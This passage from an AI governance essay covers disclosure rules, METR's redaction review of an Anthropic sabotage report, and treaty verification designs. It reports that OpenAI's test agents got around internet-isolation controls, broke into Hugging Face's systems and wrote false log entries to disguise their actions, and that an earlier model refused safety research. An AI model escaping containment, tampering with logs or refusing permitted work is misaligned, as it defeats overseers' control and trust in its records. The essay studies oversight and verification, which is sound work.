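- The AI Office receives a report on each model's risks by the time the company puts it on the market. The company may redact only what national security laws require it to. With the AI Office's agreement, it can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.
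- The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture, its test results and its safety measures.
- The public gets a summary of the risk report, but only if and insofar as publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safety or security measures.

The AI Office can compare the two versions and notice if a company has removed something merely embarrassing. Readers see only the summary, and the code does not require the company to mark or explain each removal.

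Companies send incident reports to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, but the code does not similarly require them to tell the public. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

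### California and Illinois

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. The law regulates large developers of advanced models and relies heavily on public disclosure, but legislators narrowed the disclosure requirements before passing it. An amendment listed in an analysis for the California Legislature removed risk assessments of models for internal use from the public requirements. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

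This could hide the models that most need scrutiny. Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, and they never sell some models at all. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had reserved for internal research was the main model involved in a serious breach at another company.

The state can still act on confidential summaries if they are accurate. Akerman, a law firm, noted in an alert about Illinois that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers followed their own safety plans.

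Illinois tried to fill this gap with SB 315, which its governor signed in early July 2026. From January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually to check whether it is complying, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The bill also sets rules on what auditors may see, how long records must be kept and how much of the results developers must publish, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026). Employees will have confidential channels for raising safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

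An auditor can read material that would be dangerous or costly to publish, so the public no longer has to rely entirely on the developer's word. But the developer hires the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. The fines are also small. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Damage to the company's reputation will probably matter more, so the published part of the audit is important.

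### Where military AI falls outside the rules

The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes these systems from the Act. The exclusion covers both private contractors and government agencies.

The word "exclusively" means that the Act still covers systems with both military and civilian uses. Suppose a company sells a system that analyses aerial photographs to an army for choosing targets and to a city for inspecting roofs. Because of the sale to the city, the company must make sure that the system complies with the Act, but the army's targeting remains outside it. An official who checks the roof inspections would learn little about the targeting. If the company had sold the system only to the army, the official would have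 no right to check it at all.

The EU justifies the exclusion by arguing that national security is the sole responsibility of its member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating military AI. This justification leaves open who would inspect military AI instead.

The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights has a similar gap. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law.

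The EU Act gives police and immigration authorities less freedom. When they develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, much as a chemical plant can keep its diagrams on site between inspections. Officials from the supervising authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only those with the right security clearance may read the documents. The arrangement shows that a regulator can inspect sensitive government systems under tight conditions. EU governments have accepted it for policing and border control but excluded defence.

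### METR's review of Anthropic's redactions

The best public evidence on whether AI companies redact too much comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. METR (2025) first reviewed a company's redactions in October 2025, in a pilot report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The report covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR found the redactions justified on balance.

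METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and describes the process in more detail. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report. It also answered more than two dozen questions and shared an internal review. METR sent draft comments two weeks later, and Anthropic revised its report before METR completed the final review in March.

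The public version of Anthropic's report had five redactions. METR asked four questions about them.

- What kind of information do they cover, and how much?
- Are the publicly stated reasons sound?
- Do the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do they affect any important disagreement between METR and Anthropic?

Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protection of intellectual property and the fifth as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the fifth's label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm.

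The redactions had little influence on METR's overall judgment. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it criticised some of the evidence, including a survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had used to help rule out dangerous research abilities. Five of them had at first given answers that suggested such abilities, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured the employees.

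A review of redactions can miss information that the company never put in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the facts it shared only in private correspondence, some of which changed METR's mind. METR had questioned why the new model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. It dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but readers still don't know the explanation.

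In the review, METR also disclosed that an automated check for dangerous incentives had failed to run on 4 percent of Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns. Anthropic had told METR this privately and had also had people do a basic check of the environments the automated check missed.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something. METR reworded one minor point about how training had changed since the previous model and reported no other redactions. Anthropic could also veto the entire review, though a veto would have been noticeable because Anthropic had let METR announce that the review was under way. METR wants future agreements to give companies a say only over redactions.

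### The Hugging Face investigation

Anthropic's report concerned harm that a model might do. In July 2026, outsiders had to investigate actual harm after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet while running with reduced safeguards.

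OpenAI let in two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also posted. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so neither report confirms the other.

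The visit was planned for two days. After the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data and noted that the material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning.

Before the investigation, METR argued that outsiders need extensive access to investigate an incident properly, as The Decoder reported. This table compares what METR wanted with what OpenAI provided.

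| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but not the internal model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps; they asked for further data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
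| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. A compliance body would probably have started with those subjects.

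OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it trained and used the internal model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes the removal.

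That statement is useful because the people who made it had read the missing passages, but it cannot cover subjects they were never allowed to investigate. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

### Logs that the agents had altered

The Hugging Face investigation also showed that an overseer with an unredacted log may still be unable to rely on every line. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had created while experimenting with ways to disguise their actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more successful tampering might have left no trace.

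There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had accounted for roughly 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. METR warned that the analysis contained mistakes and that the model sometimes accepted other agents' excuses too readily. METR found no specific case of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. A treaty inspector without independent software and computers would face the same problem.

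### Evaluators inside the companies

METR took no fee and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. It also acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that harsh treatment might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and proposed a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious enough incidents.

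Companies have nevertheless been voluntarily giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks of companies' internal use of AI. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

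An evaluator already at the company when something goes wrong could examine a model before the company shuts it down, without first having to negotiate entry. To be useful to the public, the evaluator would also need the right to choose its questions and publish the answers without facing a veto. Independence may be harder to keep over a long stay, because the evaluator will depend on the same staff for information every day, and METR felt pressure from that relationship after six days at OpenAI.

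## How an AI treaty's compliance body could handle secret information

OpenAI decided whether to give METR access and what it could examine. An international inspectorate would need access that a company or its government could not refuse so easily. As of December 2026, no AI treaty appears to give an international body the power to inspect a data centre. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights relies on national oversight, government reports and a conference of the parties. The United States and China, which lead in advanced AI, have agreed to hold talks, warn each other about serious incidents and limit some military uses of AI, but neither has announced any inspection arrangement.

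### The US-China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, points out that the governments had not set a start date for the channel, said which incidents would justify its use, or specified what information they would share.

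The US and China had made little visible progress by December. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working.

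VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He expected the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

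Even a short warning about an AI incident can reveal a secret. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which enters a Chinese electricity company's network. Chinese engineers need to know how to recognise the agent, which accounts it is using and whether it is still active, but they do not need the model's weights or training methods. Even so, the engineers would learn from the warning that an American model can break into such a network, and their reply may reveal how poorly the electricity company had defended it. A standard form with a few fixed questions would limit what each side discloses. Each government would still choose which incidents to report, so these exchanges could not show whether either was keeping an agreement.

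### What researchers propose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues on rules for large-scale AI, describes six largely independent layers of checks that inspectors could use. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one layer fails, another may still catch a violation.

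Each kind of check exposes different secrets. A feature inside a chip can report a result without an inspector entering the building, but a Chinese company might fear that an American chip designer had added a hidden way to spy on it. A device that taps the network between chips has access to valuable data, so it has to analyse the data on the spot and pass on only a conclusion. Whistleblowers can reveal an undeclared project that no device would find, but they may also know trade secrets unrelated to the violation. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to storing sensitive data, because a store of records for later checks would attract spies.

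*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) connects secrecy to states' willingness to sign an agreement. A government that intends to comply may still refuse inspections that would expose its military plans. It would have less reason to refuse if inspectors could confirm one fact and learn almost nothing else.

The amount of information inspectors need also depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would limit the size of training runs and certain kinds of research. Inspectors could check the size limit by tracking chips and how companies use them. To enforce the research limit, they would have to learn what scientists are working on, and an unpublished idea is much harder to reduce to a number. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence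 Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, and it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### A design with four levels of access

The illustrative design below borrows parts of the older systems and assumes a treaty that limits each training run to 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty has an inspectorate and a nine-member compliance committee, whose members serve as individuals and hold security clearances. A separate secrecy panel of three people with technical and legal experience settles disputes over what a state may withhold.

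| Who | What they see | Who rules on secrecy claims | Penalty for a leak | When material comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inspectors | Chip counts, power and network records, samples of the computation | The chief inspector on site; the state can appeal to the secrecy panel | Dismissal, loss of benefits and prosecution at home | Raw records stay at the site under joint seal, with no automatic release |
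| Cleared committee members | The inspectors' totals and margins of error; raw records only if a dispute depends on them | The secrecy panel | Removal, published censure and prosecution at home | The panel reviews the committee's files for release after five years |
| All parties | The draft finding, the methods used and the approximate size of each run | The committee; the state can appeal to the secrecy panel | The party loses access to other states' confidential papers for two years | Six weeks before the committee adopts the finding |
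| The public | The finding, the reasons, any dissent and a description of each redaction | The committee first; an independent auditor checks a sample each year | None for people who owe no duty of secrecy | Within 30 days of adoption |

A state can always withdraw a document instead of accepting the panel's ruling, as governments could in the Airbus dispute. The committee then has to decide without the document and may report that it could not confirm compliance. This gives a state that has complied a reason not to exaggerate how secret its information is.

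The penalty for parties covers leaks by governments, which the ozone and WTO rules do not penalize. To trace a leak, the secretariat could give each party a copy of the document with slightly different wording. This would identify the party if an official gave its copy to a newspaper, but not if the official only described the contents.

Companies would also need some protection against losses from leaks. The chemical weapons inspectorate does not compensate a company when inspectorate staff leak its secrets, but an AI treaty could create a fund for this, with contributions based on each party's computing capacity. The fund might cover the loss of a customer list but could hardly make up for stolen model weights, so nobody would receive a copy of the weights, and inspectors would test models only on the company's own computers.

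### Arvenia's training run

Arvenia, the imaginary solvent producer, now has a large data centre at Port Sella. It declares that a company there used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, which is below the limit. The inspectors examine a 90-day period.

The site draws 100 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough for about 71,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site can do

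71,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in 90 days. This is more than twice the limit, so the size of the site does not settle the case.

At full capacity, the declared run would have taken about 33 days, leaving the site another 57. Eight more days of training on the same model would have taken it over the limit, so the inspectors have to account for at least 49 of those 57 days. Arvenia says the chips were used on those days to answer customers' questions and train several small models. Power and network records can help check this, because the chips in a large training run exchange data in regular patterns that differ from those of ordinary customer traffic.

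Chip speed matters just as much. If better software let each chip perform 6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 33 days, and Arvenia would be in breach. The inspectors therefore need to know the actual speed, which is also one of the figures a competitor would most want.

They can check the total in another way. For a common type of model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) and each token (a short piece of text in the training data). If the company trained a model with a trillion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens, it used

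6 × 10¹² × 1.33 × 10¹³ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The size of the model and the amount of data are also trade secrets. The company could enter them into a locked computer that multiplies them and shows the inspectors only the product.

| Figure | Inspectors | Committee | All parties | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71,000 chips | Yes | Rounded | No | No |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip | Yes, at the site | Only if Arvenia disputes the result | No | No |
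| Parameters and tokens | No, only the locked computer's total | No | No | No |
| Use of the other 57 days | Full records | A summary | Whether the records were sufficient | Whether the records were sufficient |
| Total of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes, with the margin of error | Between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Below 10²⁶ |

The committee needs the margin of error to know how strong its finding can be. If the inspectors' total could be wrong by 10 percent, the run used at most 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Arvenia complied. If it could be wrong by 30 percent, the run might have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the committee could not confirm compliance.

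Other parties receive a range because an exact total would let them estimate the efficiency of the company's software. They may already know roughly how many chips the site holds from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment or from electricity records. For the same reason, the committee does not publish the length of the run. Its public finding could read:

"The Committee finds that the training run Arvenia declared at Port Sella used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that other work at the site during the inspection period did not take the model over the limit. Inspectors measured the site's chips and power use and reran randomly chosen parts of the computation. The Committee has withheld their figures to protect trade secrets and site security."

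The finding covers only one site. Arvenia could have copied the model to another data centre and continued training there, so the committee would need a reliable list of the country's large data centres before it could clear the country as a whole.

### Fingerprints and yes-or-no checks

The inspectors at Port Sella arrive after the training run, so they need to know that nobody has changed the run's records. The company can let them check this with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that doesn't reveal a file's contents but no longer matches the file if anyone changes it.

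1. During training, the company saves a record of each stage, such as the state of the model and the data it used next.
2. It adds a long random number to each record and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The random number stops a competitor from guessing the contents and checking whether the fingerprints match.
3. It gives the inspectorate the fingerprints immediately and keeps the records.
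4. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The company shows them those records and the random numbers.
5. The inspectors recalculate the fingerprints. If anyone has changed a record, its fingerprint will no longer match.

The company can hand over a single fingerprint for the whole set of records. To make it, the company combines the records' individual fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. With a million records, it can then prove that any one of them belongs to the set by supplying about 20 other fingerprints.

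A commitment proves that a record has not changed, not that it was true in the first place. The inspectors therefore repeat the computation in the chosen records on a secure computer at the site and compare the results. If 1 percent of the records are false and the inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Inspectors can sample only from the records the company committed to. They would miss a training run that it never recorded, so they also have to account for the days those records don't cover. The timing of the commitments also matters. In the Hugging Face case, agents added false entries to their own logs. A separate device that fingerprints each entry as it arrives would prevent later changes, but an agent could still write a false entry in the first place.

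A yes-or-no check would reveal even less. A sealed meter could add up a site's computing and show a green light if the total was below a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, much as the information barrier did for plutonium. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove mathematically that the committed records satisfy the rule without showing any of them to the inspectors.

These methods are at different stages of development. Programmers use hash functions every day, so an inspectorate could adopt commitments immediately. Inspectors can also repeat parts of a training run, but different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so an honest result may not match exactly. Inspectors have to allow a small difference, and a dishonest company could try to hide changes within it. Zero-knowledge proofs work for small computations but still require far too much computation for the largest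 training runs. Baker and colleagues conclude that many of the technologies in their six layers do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

The committee could use commitments for its own files too. If it published a withheld report's fingerprint alongside the finding, anyone could check, once the report was released, that it was the one the committee had when it decided. This would take almost no effort and would make it much harder to alter the record later.

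### Classified programmes

Arvenia's data centre belongs to a company. If the chips belonged to an army, the treaty could exclude the site, let inspectors in under managed access, or let the committee draw a conclusion from a refusal to admit them.

Exclusion is the easiest option to negotiate, and the EU and the Council of Europe have already chosen it, but it would weaken a limit on training more than any other option. A military site the size of Port Sella could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 41 days, and a government could move a civilian project there to avoid inspection. Reciprocity offers some protection, since a government that wants to see its rival's military sites must open its own. But two rivals might both prefer exclusion, which would leave every other country exposed to the risk.

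Recent agreements between the United States and China on military AI rely on trust. In 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced a further agreement after the Shenzhen summit, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

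Managed access is better suited to measuring how much computing a site does than to supervising what the computing is for. Inspectors can count chips and install sealed meters while the host shields everything else, because they do not need to know whether a military model studies radar signals or plans supply routes. For small sites, the count may be enough. If no chip exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a site with 20,000 chips can do at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so no run of that length could break the limit. Over a year, the same site could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would need the meters.

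If a military site's location is secret, the host could bring the sealed meters to a neutral office each month for inspectors to read. Inspectors would still need to visit the site occasionally to check that the meters were attached to all the chips, and a government might refuse even that. Meters also cannot detect chips that a government bought secretly and never declared, so inspectors would depend on sales records, foreign intelligence and whistleblowers to find them.

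The promise to keep humans involved would be harder to check. An army could commit to a log of officers' approvals for each attack, then open a few entries after the fighting ended. The log might prove that someone pressed a button, but not that the officer had enough time and information to overrule the machine. To check this, an inspector would need to see intelligence, orders and targets.

Refusing access to a military site should not by itself lead to a finding of breach, because an honest government might also refuse. The committee could have three conclusions: complied, did not comply, and could not confirm. It would use the third when a state rejected managed access and offered no reasonable alternative. Other evidence, such as large unexplained chip purchases, could then justify a finding of breach.

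The weakness of this approach is that the most powerful states probably have the most classified programmes. If the committee reports every year that it could not confirm their compliance, readers will stop paying attention, and smaller states will ask why they should admit inspectors. The treaty could attach a modest consequence to such a finding, such as losing the right to request inspections elsewhere, but this might matter little to a state with good spy satellites.

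For a limit on training, the best compromise is probably to meter the computing that armies use but exclude what their models do. Governments could keep their plans secret, and the limit would still apply to everyone. It is unclear whether any military power would accept the meters, and that political question can't be settled through treaty design.

### Rivals, spies and clearances

Chinese and American officials would each have good reason to object if a committee member from the other country could read their companies' records. Past talks suggest that the suspicion is deep. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American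 proposal for limits as a trap.

The design limits what a rival could gain. Members normally see totals and rounded figures, and they withdraw from cases involving their own country. A state could also reject a member who had recently worked for a competitor. But if it could reject anyone with links to a rival country, few experts would be left, because so many of the people with experience of the largest models work for American and Chinese companies. Training experts from other countries would help in time. Until then, the committee would have to choose between members who understand the evidence and members whom both sides trust.

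Inspectors could steal secrets by carrying hidden equipment, or by remembering what they saw and telling an intelligence service. The host can reduce the first danger by supplying standard instruments that both sides have examined, and by letting inspectors take only agreed results out of the building, but it cannot make them forget what they saw. A clever method that an inspector notices in five minutes might save a rival company months of work. Sending inspectors from several countries together makes it harder, though not impossible, for one spy service to recruit them. A rule against working for an AI company for some years afterwards would remove part of the temptation, but it might also put off the best engineers, who could earn far more in industry.

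Inspections also create a list of valuable sites, which a government at war might use to choose bombing targets. Iran's complaints about nuclear inspections show how a state can use this fear as a reason to end cooperation. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, so the list adds little danger for most commercial sites, but the objection still applies to concealed military sites.

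Access to secrets may also be unequal within the committee. National governments normally issue security clearances, and a large state could influence a case by refusing to clear a member critical of it. The treaty body could do its own vetting and pay for it, so that candidates from poorer countries would not depend on a powerful government's goodwill. Each state could reject a limited number of candidates without giving reasons, but would have to persuade the secrecy panel to exclude any others. This would work for company secrets, but a government could reply that its own law forbids it to show classified files to anyone it has not cleared. The parties would have to change those laws when they joined the treaty, and some probably would not.

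The public would have the least direct access to secret information and would have to trust the people who see it. Published reasons, dissents and the auditor's report would let outsiders check whether the committee follows its rules and treats similar cases alike. Independent researchers could also compare the committee's findings with chip sales, electricity use and satellite pictures. A rival government that had read the draft finding would have its own reasons to object if the evidence looked weak.

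None of these checks would reliably reveal a fault in a sealed meter that every inspector uses. If the meter undercounted by 20 percent, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would appear as 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the inspectors, the committee and the auditor could all approve it in good faith. Publishing the meter's design and letting outside engineers test spare copies would reduce this risk, but it would also help anyone trying to cheat the meter.
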